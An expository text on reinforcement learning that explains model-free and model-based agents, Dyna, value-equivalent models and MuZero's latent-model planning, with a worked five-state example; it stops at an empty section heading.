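# Between model-free and model-based agents: value-equivalent models, partial models and successor representations

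## Model-free and model-based agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn how to act from rewards. The agent may be a program that plays a game, a robot, or a simulated rat in a maze. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and enters a new situation. Its task is to find a way of acting that yields as much reward as possible over time.

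Researchers usually sort reinforcement learning agents into two classes. A model-free agent chooses actions using stored values or a stored policy, without predicting the states those actions lead to. A model-based agent learns how its environment works and uses that knowledge to calculate its choices. Quite a few agents fit neither description. Some learn a model that leaves out most of what happens around them, and others store predictions that are neither values nor a step-by-step account of the environment. The two pure cases come first because the agents in between use their components and mathematics.

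### The decision problem

The standard description of the environment is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. Its reward function R(s, a) gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and its transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that state s′ comes next. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state doesn't depend on anything earlier. The agent also sees which state it is in. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the Markov decision process as a special case of a broader problem in which the agent gets only partial observations, like a robot that sees the corridor ahead but not the rest of the maze.

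A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the discounted sum, or return:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction goes on forever, and makes early rewards count more than late ones. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

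The value function V_π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and then follows π.

These definitions involve a sum that may never end, but the sum has a convenient structure. The return now equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step on. So if someone supplies a number v(s) for every state, one can calculate a new number for every state by looking a single step ahead:

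(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

This is the Bellman update, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, it is the reward for the next step plus the discounted expected value of the state that follows. The function v can be anything, including a bad guess. The value function V_π is the one function that the update leaves unchanged. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average:

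V*(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

An agent that knows the right-hand side for each action can act optimally by taking the action with the largest result.

### A five-state example

The running example is an environment with five states. The agent starts in state 1, where the action left leads to room 2 and the action right leads to room 3. Room 2 leads to end 4, which has a reward of 10, and room 3 leads to end 5, which has a reward of 8. Both actions have the same effect inside a room, so the agent's choice matters only in state 1. The agent collects the reward in the end state, and the episode stops there. All other rewards are zero, every transition is deterministic, and the discount is 0.9.

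The values follow by working backwards. End 4 is worth 10 and end 5 is worth 8, since nothing comes after them. For the rooms,

V(2) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

V(3) = 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2

and for the two actions in state 1,

Q(1, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

Q(1, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48

The best action is left, and the value of state 1 under the best policy is 8.1. An agent that chose between the two actions in state 1 by tossing a fair coin would get the average of their values, 7.29, so a state's value depends on the policy as well as the environment.

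This calculation used full knowledge of where each action leads. A learning agent starts without that knowledge. Model-free and model-based agents compensate for this in different ways.

### Learning stored values

Temporal-difference learning is the classic model-free method. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the first formal results on it and illustrated it with weather forecasting. Suppose a forecaster gives Saturday a 50% chance of rain on Monday and a 75% chance on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday and compares every forecast with the actual weather. A temporal-difference learner instead raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available. It needs less memory because it does not have to store the whole week's forecasts until Saturday, and it spreads its computation evenly over the week.

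Applied to values, the method works as follows. The agent moves from s to s′, receives the reward r, and adjusts one stored number:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the step the agent has just taken. The new estimate is a one-sample version of the Bellman update. It contains no transition probabilities because the environment supplies the next state, and over many visits the more likely next states occur more often.

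State values alone do not settle what to do, however. An agent that knows room 2 is worth 9 and room 3 is worth 7.2 still has to know which action leads to which room. Model-free agents avoid the problem by storing action values. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

and the agent picks the action with the largest stored number, apart from occasional experiments with other actions.

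In the five-state example, every stored value starts at zero, and α can safely be set to 1 because nothing is random. On the first trip to the left, the agent learns only that end 4 is worth 10. On the second trip it learns that room 2 is worth 9, and on the third that going left in state 1 is worth 8.1. The right side takes another three trips. Information about reward travels back one state per episode, so a corridor of fifty rooms would take about fifty episodes.

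Choosing an action takes almost no computation, since the agent looks up a few numbers and takes the largest. Storage is also modest, at 4,000 numbers for 1,000 states and four actions. Learning, however, takes a lot of experience. Murphy notes that Rainbow, a model-free program for Atari video games, needs millions of frames, equivalent to many days of play, and that OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

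The other weakness is that the agent adapts slowly when the environment changes. The stored 8.1 includes no record of where it came from, and it would be the same number if going left gave a reward of 8.1 immediately and ended the episode. If the agent later finds a different reward at one of the ends, it can correct the value of that end, but nothing in its memory connects that end to the choice in state 1. It has to walk the route again, perhaps many times, before the correction reaches state 1.

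### Planning with a learned transition model

A model-based agent stores a model of one-step transitions and rewards and derives the values from it. In a small environment, it can learn the transition model by counting transitions. If it has taken action a in state s twenty times and reached s′ five times, its estimate of P(s′ | s, a) is 0.25. It estimates the reward function by averaging the rewards it received.

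Value iteration turns these estimates into values. The agent starts from any guess, applies the Bellman update with the maximum over actions to every state, and repeats the sweep until the numbers stop changing. With the correct model of the five-state example and a starting guess of zero, the sweeps go like this:

| State | Start | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
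| Room 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Room 3 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| End 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| End 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Information about rewards again spreads back one state at a time, but now within the agent's own computation. The agent has to visit each part of the environment only often enough to learn its transitions and rewards.

The method always converges when the discount γ is below 1, because each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by γ or less. In the example, the largest error is 10 at the start, 9 after one sweep, 8.1 after two and zero after three. Cutting the largest error to a tenth takes at most 22 sweeps when γ is 0.9, and at most 230 when γ is 0.99.

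A single sweep can take a lot of computation, though. It covers every state, action and possible next state, so 1,000 states and four actions mean up to four million transition probabilities to store and process. The number of states also tends to grow very quickly as an environment gets more complex. An environment made of 30 on-off switches has more than a billion states, too many for any agent to sweep through between two actions.

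An agent can avoid the full sweep by planning only from the current state, searching forward through the possible futures to a fixed depth. But the work grows exponentially with depth. If there are four actions, and each can lead to three different states, a complete search ten steps deep has about 62 billion branches at the bottom, so practical planners sample or prune the branches.

The extra computation makes a model-based agent more flexible. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, describe the difference from model-free agents as categorical rather than a matter of learning speed. Once a model-based agent has learned about a new reward or a blocked passage in one place, it can choose correctly in distant places without further training. A model-free agent generally has to experience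 whole routes from where it makes the choice to where the change occurred before it can do the same.

This works only if the agent has noticed the change, since an outdated model yields outdated plans. The model must also be accurate where the planner uses it, a requirement that doesn't apply to a temporal-difference learner because it has no model. Murphy warns that a planner may query the model about states for which the agent has no data, and then learn the wrong thing from its predictions.

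### Dyna: mixing the two

The two methods apply nearly the same update, but differ in whether the next state comes from the environment or from a model. Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990) exploits this similarity. A Dyna agent learns stored values from real steps, as a model-free agent does, and also uses those steps to improve a transition model. Between real steps, it picks a state and an action, uses the model to predict the reward and next state, and applies the same temporal-difference update as it would for a real step.

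In the five-state example, two real trips, one to each side, would be enough, whereas Q-learning alone needed six. After those two trips, the model contains every transition that matters, and a few hypothetical steps in the right order fill in the values 9, 7.2, 8.1 and 6.48.

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton measured how much planning with hypothetical steps sped up learning in a six-by-nine grid maze with a reward of 1 at the goal. The agents took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for each real one. All of them improved, but those that planned improved much faster, and the agent with 100 hypothetical steps generally found and followed the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without planning had learned only the last step before the goal, while the agent with 100 hypothetical steps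 was building a policy that would extend almost back to the start by the end of the trip.

Sutton also tested three versions of Dyna, each with ten hypothetical steps per real step, in a maze that changed partway through. After 1,000 steps, he blocked the short path and opened a longer one. The two versions built on Q-learning found the detour after about 800 more steps. The third, which stored a separate policy alongside its state values, earned almost no more reward in the 2,000 steps after the change. All three had a transition model, so having one did not guarantee that an agent would recover from the change.

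In another experiment, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old path stayed usable. Only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time found the shortcut. The other two kept to the route they knew, so they missed the experience that would have corrected their models. The bonus slightly lowered the rate of reward while the maze stayed the same.

Dyna is hard to classify as either model-free or model-based. It acts by looking up stored values, as a model-free agent does, but it learns those values partly from hypothetical steps generated by a transition model. If the model is corrected, the values will change after enough of these steps. Murphy calls this use of the model background planning, in contrast to decision-time planning, where the agent consults the model when it chooses an action.

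### What the agents in between store

Dyna combines a full table of values with a full one-step model. The rest of this account covers agents that store something different from either. An agent with a value-equivalent model, such as the game-playing program MuZero, stores a model that must give the right rewards and values but need not reproduce the environment's states. An agent with a partial model stores predictions for only some features of the environment, or for only some states, actions or time spans. An agent with a successor representation stores, for each state, the expected discounted number of future visits to every state under its policy.

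## Models that only have to get values right

In most realistic environments, the exact transition model is too large to learn or store. An agent that plans therefore has to use a simpler model, with fewer parameters than the environment has transition probabilities. This model will make some errors, and the training criterion determines where they occur.

An agent usually learns a model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the transitions it has observed as probable as possible. This penalizes every wrong prediction about the next state, including predictions about details that never affect reward. A robot that learned to model a corridor this way would use part of the model's limited capacity to predict the pictures on a television on the wall.

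*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which this leads to the wrong action. The example has three states, X, Y and Z, and the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it lands in X. Y and Z always lead back to X. In X the agent chooses between actions a and b, which give different chances of staying there. The model has only one adjustable number per action, because it must give X and Z the same probability.

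| Probability of X, Y, Z as the next state | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Model trained on values | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

Y and Z are interchangeable as far as reward goes, so only the chance of staying in X matters, and a is the better action. The maximum likelihood model has exactly the right probability for Y, but that leaves 0.3 for X under action a, less than the 0.4 under b. An agent that plans with this model therefore chooses b and earns 0.625 per step in the long run instead of 0.714. The model in the last row is badly wrong about Y and Z, but its probability for X is as close to the truth as its form allows, and an agent that plans with it chooses a.

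Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues had already proposed value-aware model learning, which trains a model for its eventual use. They measured a model's error by comparing its Bellman updates with those of the environment. Since the agent doesn't know beforehand which value function it will need, they minimized the worst error over a family of candidate functions. In 2018 Farahmand published an iterative version that uses only the agent's current value estimate and refits the model as the estimate changes. This work concentrated on solving the resulting optimization problem, while Grimm and colleagues studied which models count as solutions.

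### Value equivalence

Write T_π for the Bellman update under policy π in the environment and T̃_π for the same update calculated with the model's rewards and transition probabilities. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

Each function in 𝒱 assigns a number to each state and need not be the value function of any policy. Together the two sets describe what the agent will use the model for. If the agent only applies these policies to these functions, all value-equivalent models will give it identical results, so it can pick whichever is easiest to learn.

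The five-state environment has a simple example. There, going left in state 1 leads to room 2, which leads to end 4 and a reward of 10. Take a model that is correct everywhere except that left leads straight to end 4 or end 5, with equal probability. This model is wrong about the next state every time, since the agent never reaches an end in one step. Its value for going left is

Q(1, left) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1,

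exactly as in the environment. Two errors cancel out. The model delivers the reward one step too early, which makes it worth more, but the average reward is 9 instead of 10. The value of going right is still 6.48, so an agent that plans with this model also goes left.

The model is value equivalent if 𝒱 contains only the value function of the best policy. Adding the function that equals 1 in room 2 and 0 everywhere else breaks the equivalence, because the environment's update of that function for going left is 0.9 and the model's is 0.

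### How the set of equivalent models shrinks

Each policy or function added to the sets gives a model more equations to satisfy, so the set of equivalent models can only shrink or stay the same. It always includes the true model.

Only the true model gives correct Bellman updates for all policies and all functions v. If v is zero everywhere, the update is the expected reward, so the model's rewards must be correct. If v is 1 in a single state s′ and zero elsewhere, the update for action a in state s is R(s, a) + γP(s′ | s, a), so that transition probability must also be correct. Repeating this for each s′ determines all the transition probabilities. If the agent's simplified class of models doesn't include the true one, no model in that class gives correct updates for all policies and functions.

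However, adding a function or policy does not always constrain the model further. Once the rewards are known, a weighted sum of functions already in 𝒱 adds no new constraint. In every state, the update for a policy is a weighted average of the updates for the individual actions, so with two actions it is enough to include the policy that always takes the first and the policy that always takes the second.

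Grimm and colleagues turned this into a bound. Suppose the rewards are known, and there are |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions. Then the set of equivalent transition models has at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

dimensions, which means that this many numbers are enough to pick out one model from the set. (Independence for policies has to hold separately in each state, so m is at most |A|.) For five states and two actions, an unrestricted transition model has 40 dimensions: ten state-action pairs, each with five probabilities that must add up to 1. Two policies and three functions reduce this to at most 5 × (10 − 6) = 20.

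The bound is 20 because each of the ten state-action pairs has five unknown probabilities and three equations, which leaves two free numbers per pair. The bound doesn't use the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. If that doesn't already follow from the other three equations, only one free number per pair remains, or ten in all. With five independent functions the bound is zero, and with the extra equation four suitable functions are enough.

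Solving the equations makes the collapse visible. Call the unknown probabilities that left leads from state 1 to states 1 to 5 p₁ to p₅. The functions can be the value functions of one policy, always going left, under four different reward functions. Each reward function puts a reward of 1 in a single place. For each of them, subtracting the immediate reward in state 1 (here zero) from the Bellman update and dividing by 0.9 gives one equation:

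| Only reward | Values of states 1 to 5 | Update for left in state 1 | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 2 | 0.9, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9p₁ + p₂ = 1 |
| Room 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | p₃ = 0 |
| End 4 | 0.81, 0.9, 0, 1, 0 | 0.81 | 0.81p₁ + 0.9p₂ + p₄ = 0.9 |
| End 5 | 0, 0, 0.9, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.9p₃ + p₅ = 0 |

The second and fourth rows give p₃ = p₅ = 0. Subtracting 0.9 times the first row from the third gives p₄ = 0. Since the probabilities add to 1, the first row then gives p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, so left always leads to room 2. The calculation uses only values and rewards, not observed next states. Anyone who has enough independent value functions for the same environment can work out its transition probabilities this way.

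To save capacity, an agent should stop well short of this point. One natural limit is the number of features the agent uses to represent values. Many agents represent values as a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, such as indicators for groups of similar states. A model that is value equivalent for those features is then as good as any other, because the agent cannot represent a value function for which a more accurate model would give different results. With 20 features, k is 20, regardless of the number of states.

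### Tests against maximum likelihood

Grimm and colleagues compared maximum likelihood and value equivalence as criteria for training models in three environments. In Four Rooms, which has 68 states, the agent walks through a small building towards a rewarding square, and 10% of its moves go in a random direction. In Catch, which has 250 states, it moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. In cart-pole, it balances a pole on a moving cart, and the state consists of five continuous quantities. The agent collected a million transitions by acting at random. The researchers then trained one transition model by each criterion on the same data, planned with each model, and measured how well the resulting policies did in the real environment.

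They also varied the models' capacity. In Four Rooms and Catch, they did this by restricting each action's transition matrix to rank k, which amounts to sending every transition through k intermediate clusters. In Four Rooms, a rank-10 model would store 1,360 numbers per action instead of 4,624.

In the first set of tests, 𝒱 consisted of the value functions of randomly generated policies. Over 30 runs, the value-equivalent models gave better policies than the maximum-likelihood models in every Four Rooms and Catch setting the paper reports in its main text, and their advantage was greatest when capacity was most limited. This comparison somewhat favors value equivalence, since the researchers computed those value functions exactly from the true environment, which a learning agent could not do. The second set avoided this problem by using functions that the agent itself could represent. In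 Catch these were groups of states, and in cart-pole they were five randomly initialized neural networks, redrawn at every training step. Value-equivalent models again performed much better. However, the environments were small, with a single task each, and every test measured reward on the same task that the model was trained for.

### Proper value equivalence

The original definition is stricter than planning requires. The equal-probability model fails on the function that is 1 in room 2 and 0 elsewhere, but no policy in the five-state environment has that value function. Value iteration with this model, starting from zero, also finds the value 8.1 for state 1 on the second sweep instead of the third, but the final values, which determine what the agent does, are the same.

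*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the definition by comparing the results of several updates instead of one. A model is order-k value equivalent if applying its Bellman update k times in a row gives the same result as applying the environment's update k times. The original definition is the case k = 1. If every update of a function in 𝒱 is also in 𝒱, a model that is correct for k updates is also correct for 2k, 3k and so on, because the same k updates can be repeated. A model that is correct for a multiple of k updates isn't necessarily correct for k, so replacing k with one of its multiples can enlarge the set of acceptable models.

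As k goes to infinity, the starting function stops mattering, because repeated updates always converge to the policy's value function. The requirement becomes

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

where ṽ_π is the value function of π in the model. Grimm and colleagues call this proper value equivalence. It removes the need to choose a set of functions, as each policy comes with its own. Nor does checking it take infinitely many updates. A model has the property for a policy π exactly when a single model update leaves v_π unchanged, since the only function that the model's update leaves unchanged is the model's own value function for π.

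Even when Π contains every possible policy, many wrong models usually survive. One reason is that each policy tests the model only on its own value function. Another is that the value functions of a single environment can be very similar to each other. In the five-state environment, all policies give the same values to the rooms and ends: 9, 7.2, 10 and 8. Only the value of state 1 varies, between 6.48 and 8.1. A model in which left never leads back to state 1 therefore has to satisfy just one equation for that action, besides the probabilities adding up to 1:

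9p₂ + 7.2p₃ + 10p₄ + 8p₅ = 9

The true model, p₂ = 1, is one solution, and the equal-probability model, p₄ = p₅ = 0.5, is another. Any mixture of the two is also a solution, so there are infinitely many.

A model can have proper value equivalence even if the agent never moves in it. In their proofs, Grimm and colleagues use an environment in which the agent travels around a ring of states, paired with a model in which every state leads only to itself. Each state in the model gives a reward of 1 − γ times its true value at every step, so the discounted sum of these rewards equals the true value. The same construction works in the five-state environment. In the model, the agent stays in state 1 forever and receives 0.81 per step for left and 0.648 for right. The reward per step is 1 in end 4, 0.8 in end 5, and 0.9 and 0.72 in the rooms. Every policy then has the correct value in every state,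 although the model's rewards and almost all of its transitions are wrong. This is possible only because the agent has a real choice in just one state. If it also had a choice in room 2, the value of going left would depend on what the policy did there, and a model without movement couldn't reproduce that.

All of these wrong models still give an optimal policy. Suppose a policy were optimal in the model but not in the environment. Then some other policy would have a higher value in at least one state of the environment and a lower value in none. Since every policy has the same values in the model as in the environment, that other policy would also be better in the model, so the first policy could not be optimal there.

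The argument involves comparing only deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state, so the model needs correct values only for those, but it needs them for all of those policies. If Π leaves out the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue it and lead the agent to choose something worse. There are 32 deterministic policies with two actions and five states, and more than 10⁶² with four actions and 104 states. An agent can train on only a sample of that larger set, so in practice it has no strict guarantee.

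This lets the model ignore anything that does not affect value. Grimm and colleagues prove this for environments in which the state has two parts and only the first affects the value of any policy. For the robot, the two parts would be its position in the corridor and the picture on the television. A model in which the screen always shows the same picture has proper value equivalence. The original definition, applied with all functions, would require the model to predict the pictures too.

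The researchers also trained models in a version of Four Rooms with 104 states. For each of six orders, from k = 1 to the infinite case, they started 120 models from random settings and trained each for 500,000 steps. The higher the order, the more the finished models differed from each other. When the researchers simulated the optimal policy in one of the models with proper value equivalence, the agent made many diagonal moves, which are impossible in Four Rooms. In a separate test that restricted the models' rank, requiring correct values only for deterministic policies gave better plans as capacity fell than requiring them for random policies as well. The looser requirement accepts more models, so a small model class is more likely to contain an acceptable one.

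### When equivalence is only approximate

A trained model will not match the environment's values exactly, and the target values are often estimates. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a model so that its predicted states would yield the same action values as the real ones. Early in training, the value estimates are too inaccurate to guide the model well, so the researchers kept a second training signal that directly compares the agent's internal vectors for the predicted and real states.

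*Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) replaces the exact equalities with an error tolerance ε. A model qualifies if its updates differ from the environment's by at most ε in any state. The paper also bounds how much reward an agent can lose by planning with such a model. If every deterministic policy's value in the model is within δ of its true value, the model's best policy is at most 2δ worse than the optimal one. If the one-step updates are within ε for all the relevant value functions, δ is at most ε / (1 − γ).

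With γ = 0.9, a one-step error of ε can become an error of 10ε in the values and a loss of 20ε in performance. With γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 200ε. In state 1 of the five-state environment, left is better than right by 1.62, so the agent will choose left as long as the model's one-step errors stay below 0.081. These are worst-case figures, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

A larger set of functions 𝒱 gives a stronger guarantee if the model satisfies all the equations, but a small model may not be able to. In experiments in the same paper, Grimm and colleagues found that an agent with limited capacity sometimes did better with a model that was accurate for a few functions than with one that was less accurate for many.

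### Deciding how much to learn

So far the designer has chosen the policies and functions, and the agent has looked for a model that fits them. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) lets the agent work out how much of the environment is worth learning. It builds on posterior sampling, in which the agent maintains a probability distribution over possible environments. Before each episode, the agent draws one environment from this distribution and follows the policy that would be optimal there. It then updates the distribution with what it has observed.

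An agent that uses posterior sampling keeps trying to identify every detail of its environment, even those that barely affect its reward. Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate this with an environment made up of many smaller ones that run in parallel. Each action affects all of them, and the rewards in the nth are at most 1/n. The first few account for most of what the agent can gain, but it still goes on learning about the thousandth.

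Their algorithm adds a compression step. After drawing an environment, the agent replaces it with a simplified one and acts optimally in that. It chooses the simplification using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory about how far one can compress data for a given loss of quality. The loss is the largest squared difference between the Bellman updates of the true and simplified environments, over the chosen policies and functions. The algorithm looks for the simplification that retains the least information about the true environment while keeping the expected loss at most D. Setting D = 0 requires exact value equivalence.

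The result is a bound on expected regret, the total reward the agent misses compared with an optimal policy. Over K episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most

√(Γ K ℛ(D)) + 2KH√D.

ℛ(D) is the amount of information the agent needs to learn for threshold D, and Γ limits how much regret it incurs for the information it gains. The first term is the regret from learning, which grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. The second is the regret from acting on a simplified model, which persists in every episode. With H = 10 and D = 0.0001, it is 0.2 per episode, out of a possible 10. Raising D makes the model quicker to learn but increases the second term. A designer who knows only how much information the agent can store can instead fix that amount and look for the smallest achievable loss. The bound assumes that a finite Γ exists for all episodes, and Arumugam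 and Van Roy leave the proof of this to future work.

Adding to the policies or functions for which a model must get values right never reduces the information required, and can increase it. For exact equivalence in an environment with a finite table of states, the bound on this information across all deterministic policies grows in proportion to the number of states. When Arumugam and Van Roy measured the loss only by the optimal action values, the bound grew with the square root of that number.

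### The dependence on one reward function

The main objection to value-equivalent models is that the guarantee applies only to the reward function in the model. Proper value equivalence compares value functions, which all depend on the current rewards. If the rewards change, the value functions change too, and nothing in the training ensures that the model gets the new ones right. For example, if the reward at end 5 rose, the equal-probability model would wrongly increase the value of going left. A maximum-likelihood model can also produce wrong values after such a change, but its training did not depend on the rewards.

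Defenders of value equivalence can reply that a designer who expects other rewards can include their value functions from the start. The designer may not need a function for every reward, because for a fixed policy, the value function of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their value functions. A transition model that gives correct values for each of several reward functions also gives correct values for every weighted combination of them. In the five-state environment, a reward of 1 at end 4 and a reward of 1 at end 5 cover every pair of rewards at the two ends. Either reward alone is enough to rule out the equal-probability model.

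A model that has to get values right for more functions can ignore less of the environment. When the policies cover all the actions, each new independent function lowers the bound on the dimension of the set of equivalent models by |S||A|, or ten in an environment with five states and two actions. A model with limited capacity may have to become less accurate about the current task to accommodate the others. If the agent has to be ready for any reward function, only the true transition model is adequate.

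## MuZero: planning with a latent model

Agents planned with models of this kind before the theory of value equivalence existed. The Predictron (2017) predicted values by running an internal model forward for several steps and adding up the model's rewards. It was trained only to make this total match the real return, so the steps in between did not have to correspond to anything in the environment. The Predictron did not model actions, so it could estimate values but not choose between actions. Value Prediction Networks (2017) added actions and a simple lookahead search. TreeQN (2018) built the search tree into the neural network that outputs the action values.

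MuZero, their best-known successor, combines such a model with the tree search of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). AlphaZero played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level, but its search needed the rules of the game. MuZero learned without being given the rules, yet it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On a standard set of 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, where 100% is the level of a human tester. The previous best program, the model-free R2D2, had reached 1,921%.

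### Three functions

MuZero has a latent model, which predicts its own internal vectors instead of observations. It consists of three neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r̂ᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h encodes recent observations as a vector s⁰, the latent state. In Atari, its input is the last 32 frames and 32 actions. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes any latent state and returns a policy and a value. The superscript k is the number of steps taken inside the model, so s³ is the latent state after three hypothetical actions.

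In the five-state environment, h would encode state 1 as a vector. Given that vector and the action "left", g should return a reward of 0 and a second vector, for which f should predict a value of 9. The dynamics function is deterministic, so each action leads to exactly one latent state.

### How the search uses the model

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one node at a time. The root is the encoding of the current situation, and each branch is an action. For every branch, the search records the number of visits N, the mean value Q of the futures it has tried through it, and the prior probability P that f assigns to the action.

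Each pass down the tree, or simulation, has three stages. In the first, the search starts at the root and keeps taking the action with the highest score

Q̄(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions in s, Q̄ is Q rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and c is about 1.25 in searches of the usual size. The first term favors actions that have done well so far, and the second favors actions with a high prior and few visits. In the second stage, the simulation reaches an action it has not tried before. The dynamics function then computes a new latent state and reward, and the prediction function computes a value and a policy. In the third stage, the search adds the discounted rewards along the path to the value at its end, and updates the mean of every branch on the path.

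This procedure can correct a bad prior. Suppose that in state 1 the prior is 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right, while the model's rewards and values are exact. After four simulations, the search has gone right three times and left once. The mean values are 8.1 for left and 6.48 for right, which rescale to 1 and 0. The scores are then

left: 1 + 1.25 × 0.2 × √4 / 2 = 1.25

right: 0 + 1.25 × 0.8 × √4 / 4 = 0.5

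and the fifth simulation goes left, against the prior. When the search ends, MuZero picks an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the visit counts at the root. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to find the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognize the end of the game. MuZero can query the environment for the legal moves only at the root of its search tree. Further down, the tree can contain illegal moves and continue past the end of the game, so the search works only if the networks give these branches sensible values.

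### What the training requires

MuZero trains on its own stored games. It takes a position, encodes it, and feeds the dynamics function the K actions that it really took next, with K = 5 in the original work. At each step it compares three predictions with what happened:

loss = Σ_{k=0}^{K} [ ℓ_r(r_{t+k}, r̂ᵏ) + ℓ_v(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + ℓ_p(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) ] + c′‖θ‖²

The reward target is the observed reward, and this term starts at k = 1. The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the sum of the next n discounted rewards plus the discounted value estimated by the search n steps later. The policy target π is the share of search visits to each action in that position. The last term penalizes large network weights θ.

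MuZero trains its policy to match the results of its search, so the policy and the search improve each other. The search finds somewhat better moves than the policy alone, training moves the policy towards them, and the next search uses the improved policy as its prior.

No term in MuZero's loss compares the latent state sᵏ with the encoding of the real observation k steps later. After the action left in state 1, the second latent state has to produce the right reward, value and policy, but it need not resemble h's encoding of room 2. Latent states also don't have to contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent saw.

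MuZero's loss is stricter in one respect than proper value equivalence, which compares only total values, because it also compares the rewards at each step. It would therefore penalize the equal-probability model, in which left leads straight to one of the two ends. That model predicts an average reward of 9 for the second step, where the real reward is 0.

### The link to proper value equivalence

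Grimm and colleagues proved in 2021 that a simplified form of this loss limits the proper value-equivalence error. They dropped the policy term, used squared errors throughout, and assumed that the search's value estimates equal the network's own value function v. For the policy π that generates the training data, they showed that

C × E[ Σ_k (z_{t+k} − v(sᵏ))² + (r_{t+k} − r̂ᵏ)² ] ≥ ‖v_π − T̃_π^K v_π‖².

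The right-hand side applies the model's Bellman update K times to the true value function and measures how far the result is from that function. This distance is zero for a model with proper value equivalence.

An average of squared errors is never smaller than the square of the average error, so a low loss means that the model's expected rewards and values are close to the environment's at each step. The k = 0 value term compares v with n steps of real reward plus the value of the state that follows. The distance between v and v_π is at most this gap divided by 1 − γⁿ, so a small gap means v is close to v_π. Finally, the model's error on v_π is at most the sum of three terms, all bounded by the loss: a multiple of the distance between v and v_π, the error in value after K steps, and the errors in reward along the way. The proof also assumes that v is not much worse in any single state than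 it is on average, and the constant C depends on how much worse it can be.

A loss of zero is therefore meaningful, but a small loss guarantees little. With γ = 0.997 and K = n = 5, Grimm and colleagues' formula gives C ≈ 18,000 even in the most favorable case. A loss of 0.01 then guarantees only that the error is below about 13.

The larger limitation is that the bound covers only one policy, while guaranteeing optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies with their value functions and training the model to be accurate for those policies too. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score on the 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames per game.

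### What the latent states contain

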